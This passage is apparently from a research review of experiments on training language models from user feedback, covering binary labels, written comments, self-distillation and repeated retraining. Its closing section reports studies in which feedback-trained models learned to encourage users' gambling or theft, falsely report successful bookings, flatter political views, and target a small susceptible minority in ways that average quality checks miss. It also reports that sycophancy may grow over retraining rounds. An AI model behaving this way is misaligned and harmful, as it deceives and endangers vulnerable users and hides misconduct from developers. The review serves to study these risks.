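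Their repair experiments used two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The repairs with and without a user's comment started from the same faulty answer, which avoids the problem in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The team made some of the faulty answers by taking good answers to 500 hard requests, about subjects such as software and mathematics, and planting a different error in each of four copies. One copy swapped a cause with its effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a piece of logic, such as a condition in a program. The other 1,000 answers, and the complaints about them, came from real chat logs.

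The table gives the share of repairs that fixed the problem.

| Flawed answers | Model | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two repairs of each answer without access to the comment. On the real complaints, it rated the repair made without the comment better more often than the one made with it, by 55% to 33% for Gemini 3 Flash and by 52% to 35% for Qwen3-8B. It rated the rest as ties.

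That preference can be reasonable when both repairs fixed the problem, since one may be better in other ways. But in the decisive cases, where only the repair made with the comment had worked, the judge picked it 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Ties were rare, and in 63% of the 215 decisive cases for Gemini 3 Flash, the judge preferred the repair that had failed.

These figures depend on knowing which repairs worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro also decided that, this time with access to the complaint, but humans agreed only weakly with its decisions on real complaints (a kappa of 0.24). If it often counted a repair as successful because the repair followed the complaint, even when nothing important had improved, some of the judge's apparent errors were correct.

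The planted errors provide firmer evidence. The judge did better on them, at 55% and 81%, but these results still show a real weakness.

The judge chose the good answer at least 96% of the time when the alternative was a copy that differed only in the planted error. It was less reliable when the two texts also differed in wording and layout. In an analysis of the changes, repairs made with a comment more often corrected the content, while those made without one more often polished the style.

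Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suspected that a model is bad at judging repairs of errors that it has trouble fixing itself. They had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of repairs by Qwen3-8B, where only one repair in each pair had worked. Gemini chose correctly 88% of the time on errors that it could fix with or without a comment, and 72% of the time on errors that it could fix only with a comment. When they had a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, repair about 400 answers, the main judge picked the working repair in 95% of the decisive cases. The size of the bias therefore varies a great deal with the model that made the repairs.

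This bias could explain part of the earlier results. Liu and colleagues' reward model ranked the rewrites that used a complaint very low when its input left out the complaint, which is the situation Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied. But those rewrites still didn't win a majority when the input included the complaint.

The results after training are harder to attribute to the judge. Liu's team used GPT-4 with the same judging prompt for both benchmarks, and training with the content of complaints raised scores on one and lowered them on the other. A general bias against feedback should have lowered both. GPT-4 may have overlooked more corrections on WildBench because that benchmark's tasks are harder, but nobody has tested this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training as well, although their experiments only had models revise answers.

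### How much a bare "wrong" is worth

The same study comes closer than the others to measuring what is lost when a complaint is reduced to a negative label. For a sample of the planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote comments at three levels of detail. The most detailed comments gave the correction. The middle level identified the problem without correcting it, as in "I think the location is wrong." The least detailed comments, such as "Wrong" or "Nope", expressed only disapproval.

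| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash: fixed | Qwen3-8B: fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the correction | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, a bare "wrong" provided about a third of the benefit of a full correction. Qwen3-8B's improvement of 10 points is fairly convincing, but Gemini's improvement of 3 points is less so because the test used only about 400 answers. The bare comment helped Gemini with three of the four types of error but lowered its success rate by 5 points on the fourth, in which cause and effect are swapped.

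The result shows that polarity contains useful information, but polarity-only training uses it differently. A model that reads "wrong" before revising can use everything else it knows to look for the mistake in its answer. A minus in the training data makes the whole answer less likely without giving the model a chance to look for the mistake. Every "wrong" in this experiment was also accurate because the team had planted the errors, whereas users sometimes reject good answers.

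A developer whose log contains only thumbs-down clicks could still try the same approach by asking a model to find and fix the fault in each rejected answer, then training on the corrected answers. Jin and colleagues tested something similar with slightly more information. They simulated users who said where the error was in 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems, for example that step 3 looked wrong, but not how to fix it. They then had Llama rewrite the solutions and trained it on the results. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. They compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so some of the gain might have come from rewriting the solutions, even without the comments.

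### Finding the words that the user objected to

A label on a whole answer doesn't solve the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which parts of the answer earned the label. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's next message to solve it, in a method they call self-distillation. *Distillation* normally means training one model to match the outputs of a stronger one. In self-distillation, the model learns to match the outputs it produces when it has also read the user's next message.

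Suppose the model gave answer *y* to conversation *x*, and the user then wrote message *o*. The method goes through the answer one token at a time. For each token *yᵢ*, it compares the probability that the model gives the token normally with the probability it gives when *o* is added to the prompt as a hint about what the user will say:

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ].

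Aᵢ is positive if the hint makes a token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. Training moves the token's normal probability in the same direction.

In the paper's example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." A model that has read this complaint would probably still start with "YES", but it would be much less likely to continue. Suppose the probability of "YES" rises from 0.80 to 0.84 and that of the comma after it drops from 0.60 to 0.06. Then Aᵢ is about +0.05 for "YES" and −2.3 for the comma, so training barely changes the correct part of the answer and discourages the unwanted explanation. A negative label on the whole answer would have discouraged "YES" as well.

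Because its target is a full set of probabilities for the next token, self-distillation also specifies which alternatives should gain the probability taken from a bad answer. Plus and minus labels leave this open. If the next message is unrelated to the answer, the hint barely changes the probabilities. When a user who had asked for an email followed up with "What is 27*4?", the values of Aᵢ were close to zero throughout, so nobody needed to detect and discard that message.

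Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. They repeated the training on the same number of random, unfiltered WildChat conversations.

| Benchmark | Before | WildFeedback | Unfiltered WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
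| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

All five scores rose with the WildFeedback conversations. The gains were smaller with the unfiltered conversations, and the score on hard prompts fell by 0.6 points. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, gained slightly or stayed level on every benchmark. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, where its score had halved when it was trained to imitate the logged answers, and lost 1.2 points on hard prompts.

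A log that badly damages a model through imitation can improve the same model through self-distillation. The content of the users' messages may not explain the difference, because imitation can only make logged answers more likely, while self-distillation can also make parts of them less likely. KTO can also make answers less likely, using only a disapproval label. The paper doesn't include a baseline that uses only approval or disapproval labels, which would have shown how much of the benefit depends on the user's words.

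In a second set of experiments, the models learned from reactions to their own answers. A simulated user preferred short, casual explanations for beginners and commented on each reply. A judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's answers to the original model's over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and over 95% after 200. When the user's preference reversed, the model soon adapted. The same language model simulated the user and judged the results, which probably made the task easier than learning from a person.

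A proof in the paper connects the method with what users want. It assumes that users choose their next message partly based on how satisfied they are, and that the model takes this message into account as an ideal statistician would. Under these assumptions, the log-ratio for a whole answer equals, on average, the user's satisfaction minus a normalising term that also depends on the answer. If an answer pleases the user by the same amount whatever they write next, the two terms cancel and the model learns nothing from it.

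Self-distillation also cannot distinguish good requests from bad ones. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" receive large negative values. The model will write work emails more formally for everyone, even though other users may prefer a casual tone. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit such training to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

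### Why praise may need only a plus

Most experiments on the content of feedback have studied complaints. Praise usually has less content, and *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with it. Kara and Ersoy trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to solve mathematics problems by self-distillation, using comments from a larger model in place of a user's message.

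When the comment only confirmed that a solution was correct, without repeating it, self-distillation lowered the probability of tokens throughout the solution. This happened because the model, given a comment that didn't include the original wording, would have worded the solution somewhat differently, so training slightly penalized the original wording. The effect disappeared when the comment repeated the correct steps word for word.

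Kara and Ersoy illustrate this problem with a single solution, so it is unclear how common it is. But users do give praise like "perfect, thanks", which doesn't quote the answer. A plus label would have raised the probability of every token in the correct solution. A developer might therefore do better to train on the plus label when users praise an answer and on the content of their message when they complain, though no experiment has yet tested that combination.

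### Written comments against right-or-wrong scores

Kara and Ersoy also made one of the few direct comparisons between training on a binary score and training on a written comment. The first version used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several solutions to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each solution scored 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise. The second version used self-distillation with a reference solution as the hint. The third also used self-distillation, but the hint was a step-by-step critique that repeated the correct steps and replaced the first wrong one.

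| Training signal | Average accuracy | Problems with a correct majority answer (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 19.7% | 8 |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 13 |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 17 |

The reference solution did worse than the critique even though it was complete and correct. It often differed in approach from the model's solution, so using it discouraged correct steps along with wrong ones. This evidence suggests that feedback content helps most when it refers to the answer the model gave.

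The large gap between the critique and the binary score is weaker evidence about users. The critic had seen the reference solution, and after the first error it wrote out the rest of the working, which is far more than a user normally provides. The test had only 30 problems, and the researchers used those same problems to choose the best point in training for each measure, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. To keep the amount of computation equal, they gave GRPO an eighth as many problems per training step, although every method went through the full training set seven times.

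The advantage nearly disappeared when the comments came from a less generous source. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-nano give each answer a written comment and a numerical score. They used the comments to train what they call a *feedback-conditional policy*. Each training example places the comment before the request, and the model learns to produce the answer that received that comment. When the model is in use, the developer puts a favourable comment before the request, and the model produces the kind of answer that would receive it.

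With enough data, a model trained in this way gives answer *y* to prompt *x* under comment *c* with probability

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(c | x, y),

where P(c | x, y) is the chance that the answer draws the comment. If the only possible comments were "good" and "bad", this chance would be the approval rate, and asking for "good" would give the same result as ideal positives-only fine-tuning. Any advantage has to come from richer comments. A model that has seen "correct but long-winded" and "concise but wrong" might be able to produce an answer that is both correct and concise, even if such answers are rare in its training data.

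With this method, the model also learns from bad answers, by associating them with negative comments rather than suppressing them. Before training, the model solved 63.8% of a set of 500 mathematics problems. After training, it solved 68.5% when the prompt contained a favourable comment and 17.1% when it contained a damning one, so learning to imitate bad answers on request evidently didn't make its good answers worse.

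The table compares feedback-conditional training with methods that use scores or correctness labels, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B. Online training, as in the WildReward experiments, also uses feedback on new answers that the model generates during training.

| Training | Signal | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers, offline | Right or wrong | 30.4% | 44.6% |
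| Feedback-conditional, offline | Comments | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO, online | Scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | Right or wrong, then scores | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, then online | Comments | 38.7% | 47.8% |

In offline training, imitating only the correct answers worked slightly better than using the comments. This is effectively positives-only fine-tuning with perfect label precision, which isn't possible with labels from a chat log. In online training, the comments and the best score-based methods scored within half a point of each other. So for problems with a definite right answer, reliable labels worked about as well as GPT-5-nano's comments. Comments might have more of an advantage on open-ended requests, where an answer can be good in one respect and bad in another, but Luo and colleagues tested only reasoning and following precise instructions.

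They also asked GPT-5-nano for comments in two styles. The model averaged 32.8% on the mathematics tests when trained on casual, sometimes vague comments like an ordinary user's, and 35.3% when trained on comments like a professional reviewer's. Both scores were well above the untrained model's 27.0%, so rough comments were still useful. In online training, when the favourable comments asked for concise answers, the model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, until the team removed those comments.

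Training on the content of comments can also degrade a model. Luo and colleagues also tried critique fine-tuning, which trains a model to write the comment when given the request and the answer. This method had worked in earlier research with detailed critiques. With brief critiques from GPT-5-nano, the model's average accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%, a much steeper drop than any Liu and colleagues found with plus and minus labels.

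## Experiments that repeat the cycle of use and retraining

Most of the experiments so far trained a model once, on a fixed set of data. A developer who trains a model on user feedback would probably retrain it repeatedly, each time on reactions to the newest version, so an error in one round would affect the data for the next.

Under the formula for ideal positives-only fine-tuning, repeated rounds can greatly change how often a model gives each answer. In the earlier four-answer example, where users praised the correct answer D three times as often as any wrong one, D rises from 5% to 97% of answers after six rounds. If users instead praise the wrong answer A 95% of the time and D 90% of the time, A rises from 50% to 93% after six rounds, while D is still near 7%. The formula assumes unlimited data and constant approval rates, neither of which holds in real experiments.

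### People directing a model that picks shapes

The clearest success is RESPECT, in which Chen and colleagues had people play a picture-selection game with a model. Both players see ten tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric pieces. Three to five of them are targets, and only the person knows which. The person describes the targets in writing, and the model selects or deselects figures until it has exactly the right set or the players run out of turns.

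The model was IDEFICS2-8B, which handles images and text. After brief training on 90 turns from games between people, it succeeded in 31.4% of games. The original IDEFICS2-8B, without the game training, read the person's follow-up messages and labelled each of the player model's actions as positive or negative in one version, and as positive, neutral or negative in the other.

Chen and colleagues combined these two labelling schemes with their three training methods. Each of the six variants played about 330 new games per round, and the team then retrained it on all its games so far. The table gives the percentage of games that succeeded.

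| Training method | Labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives only | Two | 31.4 | 55.1 | 66.9 | 78.7 |
| Positives only | Three | 31.4 | 55.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| Policy gradient | Two | 31.4 | 50.0 | 64.4 | 70.7 |
| Policy gradient | Three | 31.4 | 56.8 | 62.4 | 70.3 |
| KTO | Two | 31.4 | 45.1 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| KTO | Three | 31.4 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 66.1 |

The team continued only the best variant, which succeeded in 77.1%, 77.3% and 81.9% of its games in the next three rounds. During the last round they also tested the starting model again, and it succeeded in 33.0% of its games. The improvement therefore came from the training, not from people getting better at instructing the model. Pairs of people succeeded in every game.

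Success fell twice from one round to the next, by 5.1 points for KTO with two labels and by 1.6 points for the best variant in round four. With about 330 games per round, chance could explain either drop, but the KTO model had a real problem because it had begun to produce meaningless commands such as "Deselect select select". All six variants still finished well above their starting level at the game. Chen and colleagues think the models probably lost some general abilities, which the game didn't test.

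### Why the complaints added so little

Both variants that trained only on positive feedback finished ahead of all four that also used complaints. The lead over the policy gradient was 8 points with two labels, which is probably more than chance, and under 4 points with three labels, which may be chance. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a complaint rules out one action without indicating which of the many others was right.

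Labelling errors may also have contributed. More than 90% of the reader model's positive labels were correct, if labels for actions that left the user neutral are counted as correct. But about 15% of all its labels were negative labels given to actions that had satisfied the user. For example, it sometimes failed to recognise that a person who moves on to the next target is content with the last selection. Negative labels outnumbered positive ones by between two and three to one, especially in the early rounds, so roughly a fifth of the negative labels in the training data were wrong. Positives-only fine-tuning discards these labels, while the other methods use them and so train the model against good actions.

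As the model improved over the rounds, even the actions that drew complaints became more similar to what human annotators said they would have selected at the same turn. A complaint in a late round was therefore more likely to suppress an action that was nearly right.

KTO's poor result is harder to interpret. With the other two methods, the team restarted from the same early model each round and trained it on the accumulated data. With KTO, they kept training the previous round's model, an approach that had worked better in pilot studies. They also used a higher learning rate and more passes over the data than the original KTO recipe. Any of these choices could have caused the breakdown.

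### What made the game favourable

The players knew the right answer and saw every action immediately, and the interface marked wrongly selected figures in red. They were paid workers who earned a bonus for success, so they had little reason to thank the model for a failed attempt. Each action was a short command, which made it easier to connect a reaction to its cause than in a long chat answer.

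RESPECT had no control that trained on the model's actions without selecting the approved ones. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) included such a control, in an experiment that used a computer program in place of users. Qwen3-4B attempted 1,000 puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, the program checked each solution, and the team fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. They repeated this for five generations, keeping the shortest correct solution found so far for each puzzle.

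| Generation | Puzzles solved, trained on correct solutions | Puzzles solved, trained on all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 109.6 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 132.0 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 148.6 | 84.3 |
| 4 | 142.0 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 154.0 | 79.3 |

Training on every attempt gave about a quarter of the final gain, perhaps because the model became more reliable at writing plans in the required format. Selecting which attempts to train on produced the rest, with less than a tenth as much training data. On two other kinds of puzzle, the number solved roughly tripled for one and quintupled for the other. The model was given the same puzzles in every generation, so some of the gain may come from remembering its earlier solutions, although later generations also found longer plans.

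Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on accepted answers moves a model in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. They warn that when users decide which answers to accept, this reward is hidden from the developer and may conflict with safety training. Their experiment used a checking program that never made a mistake, so it shows what repeated selection can achieve when every accepted answer is correct.

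### A year of nightly retraining

Kongsilp tested what happens when the selection is less reliable. This single-author study covers 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year, with two small Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. All the users were simulated.

Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the smaller model attempted 30 shopping requests, the simulated user reacted to each attempt, and a judge decided which attempts to accept. Overnight, the model trained to imitate the accepted attempts, along with recent ones from earlier nights. A regular test on 50 requests that the model never trained on scored how well its purchases matched the requests, from 0 to 100.

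The model learned little beyond how to complete a purchase. Before training, it bought something on 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks of training on attempts that had truly succeeded, it bought something on 99%, but its purchases matched the requests slightly less well than before.

A rejected attempt usually led to one retry or went unused. If the judge accepted the retry, it was added to the training data, and the model was also trained with DPO to prefer it to the failed attempt. The study therefore mainly tests fine-tuning on accepted answers alone, and can't show what happens when a developer suppresses every answer that drew a complaint.

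Kongsilp compared several judges. The simplest used the shop's own score, which a real service wouldn't have. Another applied a fixed rule to the kind of reaction the simulated user had chosen, so it never misread one. In other runs, the model judged its own attempts, with or without the user's comments. The last judge was a separate small model that read only the request and the user's reaction. Kongsilp built three versions of this judge and kept each one fixed during the runs.

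The table gives exam scores after 14 days, averaged over five runs, or over four where the model judged itself without the user's words. The starting score was about 13. The "plain" user either gave a stock reply that depended on the outcome or stayed silent. The "realistic" user could also give up politely, reply vaguely or move on without comment.

| Judge | Simulated user | Average score | Standard deviation |
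|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Plain | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Shop's own score | Plain | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| User's verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| Model itself | Plain | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| Model itself, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| First reader | Plain | 39.7 | 21.3 |
| Second reader | Realistic | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| Third reader | Realistic | 45.1 | 25.3 |

By day 7, the models that judged themselves had reached scores of 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, but all nine runs then declined. A test that ended after a week would therefore have made self-judging look successful. In a separate set of year-long runs that used the user's words, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A model trained on truly successful attempts scored 61 on day 365, so a year of nightly training was not harmful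 in itself.

Kongsilp also tried to protect earlier learning with three changes to the adapter, the small set of added weights that the training adjusts. None of them prevented the decline.

### Politeness after a failure

The second reader's results were the most divided. Two of its five runs reached 55 and 57, close to the score with the shop's own judgments. The other three dropped to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of the three had trained on one to three attempts in which the model bought nothing and the user thanked it warmly before leaving, as in the failed search for loafers described earlier.

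Such mistakes were likely from the start because the untrained model failed so often. It left about 80% of exam tasks without a purchase, which would be 24 of a day's 30 requests. The simulated user was set to give up after about half of such failures, or about 12 times on the first day. In a test on recorded reactions, the second reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success. At that rate, it would mistake about two failures for successes on the first day, when there were few real successes to outweigh them.

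The model could then get stuck, because a model that has learned to leave without buying fails more often, and some of the added failures also receive thanks. In the three collapsed runs, at least 96% of accepted attempts were failures.

The third reader scored a reaction only if it gave a clear verdict on the result. In the same test, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints. At that rate, about one run in eight would accept a failure on the first day. One of its five runs did, and fell to 0. The other four were at 53 to 60 after two weeks, compared with 63 for the shop's own score.

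That test somewhat favoured the third reader, because Kongsilp built that reader after seeing the second one's mistakes, and its labelling instructions included an example almost identical to the shopper's farewell in the loafers case. The third reader's extra caution also lowered the share of plain acceptances it recognised from 70% to 59%.

### Clean lessons that faded

Kongsilp extended the third reader's runs to 60 days. The four good runs fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, when they did about as badly as models that judged themselves. At most 10% of the attempts they had learned from were failures, so mistaken praise doesn't readily explain the decline.

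The models had few examples to learn from, because the reader accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the shop's own score. Scarcity alone may not explain the problem, since models trained with the first reader kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer examples. But two weeks may have been too short for the problem to appear.

Another possibility is that the model overfitted to the same few purchases through repetition. Each night's training drew on the 150 most recent examples, each a single step of an attempt. Attempts took three or four steps, so the pool held about 40 of them. At 20 new attempts a day, each stayed in the pool for about two days, but at two a day, each stayed for about three weeks. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and proposes limiting the runs judged by the shop's own score to two accepted attempts a day. If those runs also declined, the cause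 would be the small number of examples rather than how the reader chose them.

### When the user can't see the outcome

The shopper in WebShop always knew what the model had bought. Kongsilp removed this advantage with τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. The models practised on airline and retail requests for 30 days, and their exam also included telecom requests, which they never practised.

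Customers often sincerely thanked the model for work it had not done. In one conversation, a customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model failed to complete the task, but the customer replied that everything was perfect. The third reader correctly read this reply as approval. Of the conversations this reader accepted, 80% were failures.

The table gives the percentage of exam tasks completed before and after the 30 days, averaged over three runs.

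| Model | Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | True outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7B | Third reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6B | True outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| 0.6B | Third reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

With the reader as judge, the larger model's score over all tasks fell from 23% to 4%. This is degradation in the strict sense, since the model was trained on approval that the reader had interpreted correctly. Training on true outcomes also lowered the overall score, to 13%. About three-quarters of the successful examples used in that training came from airline requests, so the model may have become narrower. The clearest evidence against relying on thanks is the score on airline requests, which was 2% with the reader as judge and 35% with true outcomes. On the other requests, scores fell with either judge, and differences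 of less than about 10 points are within the noise. Kongsilp ran no untrained comparison on this benchmark.

A more accurate reader wouldn't help here, because the customer's words contain no information about the database. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn through stored memories rather than retraining. It takes its one-bit verdict from the final state of the database, and gives a customer's confirmation that the problem is resolved as a real-world equivalent. In Kongsilp's experiment, these two signals disagreed in most of the conversations the reader accepted.

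### Whether failures among the lessons predict the result

Across 97 of the WebShop runs, those with a higher share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to have lower exam scores after 14 days. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and ranges from −1 to 1, was −0.81. It was −0.61 without the runs judged by the shop's own score, in which the model never learned from a failed attempt.

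Some of this correlation is circular, because a model that has stopped buying can produce only failures. The first night is a fairer test, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used one of the readers, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or above, and the remaining one never learned from anything.

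A single bad example did so much damage partly because the readers accepted at most six attempts on the first night. A service with thousands of users would average over far more reactions, so one misread farewell would have little effect. But the τ²-bench problem would remain at any scale, because thousands of customers who can't see the outcome would make the same mistake.

### A loop in which polarity beat content

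*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model on whether feedback was positive or negative with training it on what the feedback said, while the model was in use. Three simulated users each had a preference that they didn't mention in their first message. A student wanted homework answers without formatting that looked like AI writing, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, was trained after every 16 collected samples.

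In the polarity-only version, a judge model scored each reply +1, 0 or −1 from the user's next message. In the content version, the judge turned any correction into a short hint for self-distillation. A third version used both. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions needed before the model's first reply met the user's preference three times in a row, so a lower count is better.

| Method | One model shared by the three users | A separate model for each user |
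|---|---|---|
| Polarity only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Content only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Both | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 (stored notes, no retraining) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored notes, no retraining) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training on polarity worked faster than training on content alone, in part because polarity was available more often. A message such as "thanks, looks good" gives a score but no hint. The scores also applied to the model's own recent replies, so complaints penalized things it was still likely to say. Theory suggests that negative scores are most useful in that case.

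The preferences were unusually easy to learn from a single bit because each concerned one visible feature of the reply, and the measure rewarded only that feature. The teaching assistant was satisfied with any comment that was long enough, so a model could have succeeded by padding its comments. The number of sessions would not show whether the grades or the homework answers became less accurate.

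Storing feedback leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee improvement. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen3-8B access to past conversations with simulated users, whose comments drew on reference answers or grading criteria. It tested three dedicated memory systems and four simple search methods on seven groups of tasks. No system beat the plain model on every group, and on two groups the plain model beat them all. Mem0 scored below the plain model on all five groups where it could run in reasonable time. Performance also fluctuated as feedback accumulated, especially on legal and academic tasks.

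### Whether a trait grows from one version to the next

A model could also pass on a habit that users like, and the habit could grow stronger with each round of retraining. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, trained small models to show traits such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone and sycophancy. Without involving any users, they then repeatedly trained models on the previous version's answers and had GPT-4o-mini rate the strength of the trait.

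When each cycle started again from the initial model and trained it only to imitate the previous version's answers, the traits usually faded or stayed the same. The few increases were fragile. For example, one run strengthened superstitious optimism, but the team repeated it ten times with different random seeds and never saw the increase again. This fits the formula for positives-only fine-tuning, in which probabilities don't change if users approve of every answer equally often.

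The results changed when the team used DPO and continued training from the latest version in each cycle. They always treated the latest version's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, to represent users who consistently favour the newest model. Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone then grew stronger over a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. GPT-4o-mini usually still rated the answers as coherent, although the sentences became very short in some runs. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model.

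Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. Their result may also help explain KTO's trouble in RESPECT, where KTO was the only method that continued training from the previous round's model. But this isn't always harmful, since Kongsilp's models also continued from the previous night's weights, and the one trained on true successes kept its gains for a year.

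The DPO experiments didn't include sycophancy, but Roe and colleagues consider it a natural candidate for this kind of growth because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers.

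## Simulations in which models game users or users game models

In the experiments so far, most wrong labels were accidents, such as a polite farewell that a reader model mistook for approval. Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Training favours any answer that earns approval, including flattery and false reports of success, so a model can learn to win undeserved approval. Users can also vote dishonestly to change what the model tells everyone else.

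### A chatbot trained to please simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users. The model's developer had already trained it to avoid harmful answers. The team chose four settings in which pleasing users can conflict with helping them.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
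|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Struggles with a habit such as gambling, drinking or theft | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the failure | To report a false success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Action advice | Wonders whether to try something risky for the first time | Advice that leads the user to try it, since the experience is always pleasant | To leave out the risks |
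| Political questions | Hints at a political opinion | Agreement | To agree, even with extreme views |

Another copy of Llama rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view, except in action advice, where GPT-4o-mini did the rating. Of every 160 conversations, the team labelled the ten highest-rated as thumbs up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs down, and left out the rest. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

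Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested ways to avoid notice. Before training, the model had behaved well in most settings, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

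Fine-tuning a model only on the highest-rated conversations produced similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Leaving out complaints had helped in the picture-selection game, but it offers no protection here because the praise itself is misleading.

### Singling out two users in a hundred

Few people who seek help with an addiction want a chatbot to encourage it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. Some rewarded harmful encouragement, and notes in the model's prompt described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The others preferred sound advice, and the notes described them as independent.

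Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving well with everyone else. When two users differed only in the notes about them, it encouraged one and cautioned the other.

A hypothetical calculation shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose ordinary users approve of an honest answer 70% of the time and a flattering one 60% of the time, while the susceptible 2% always approve of the flattering answer and never of the honest one.

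| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone the honest answer | 68.6% |
| Gives everyone the flattering answer | 60.8% |
| Flatters only the susceptible users | 70.6% |

A model that can't tell users apart gets the most approval by being honest. If it can tell which users are susceptible to flattery, it gets 2 points more by flattering that minority. The gain shrinks when susceptible users are rarer, but it doesn't disappear.

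The model can learn to target susceptible users even when their notes don't describe them as gullible. In follow-up tests, half of the users were susceptible. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target them faster than it had with the original notes. When the notes and opening messages were identical, the model had to rely on the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

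### Why average quality checks miss it

If 2% of users are susceptible, a developer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from those users. If an LLM judge scores answers from 1 to 10 and the harmful ones fall from 10 to 1, the average would drop by only 0.18 points, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

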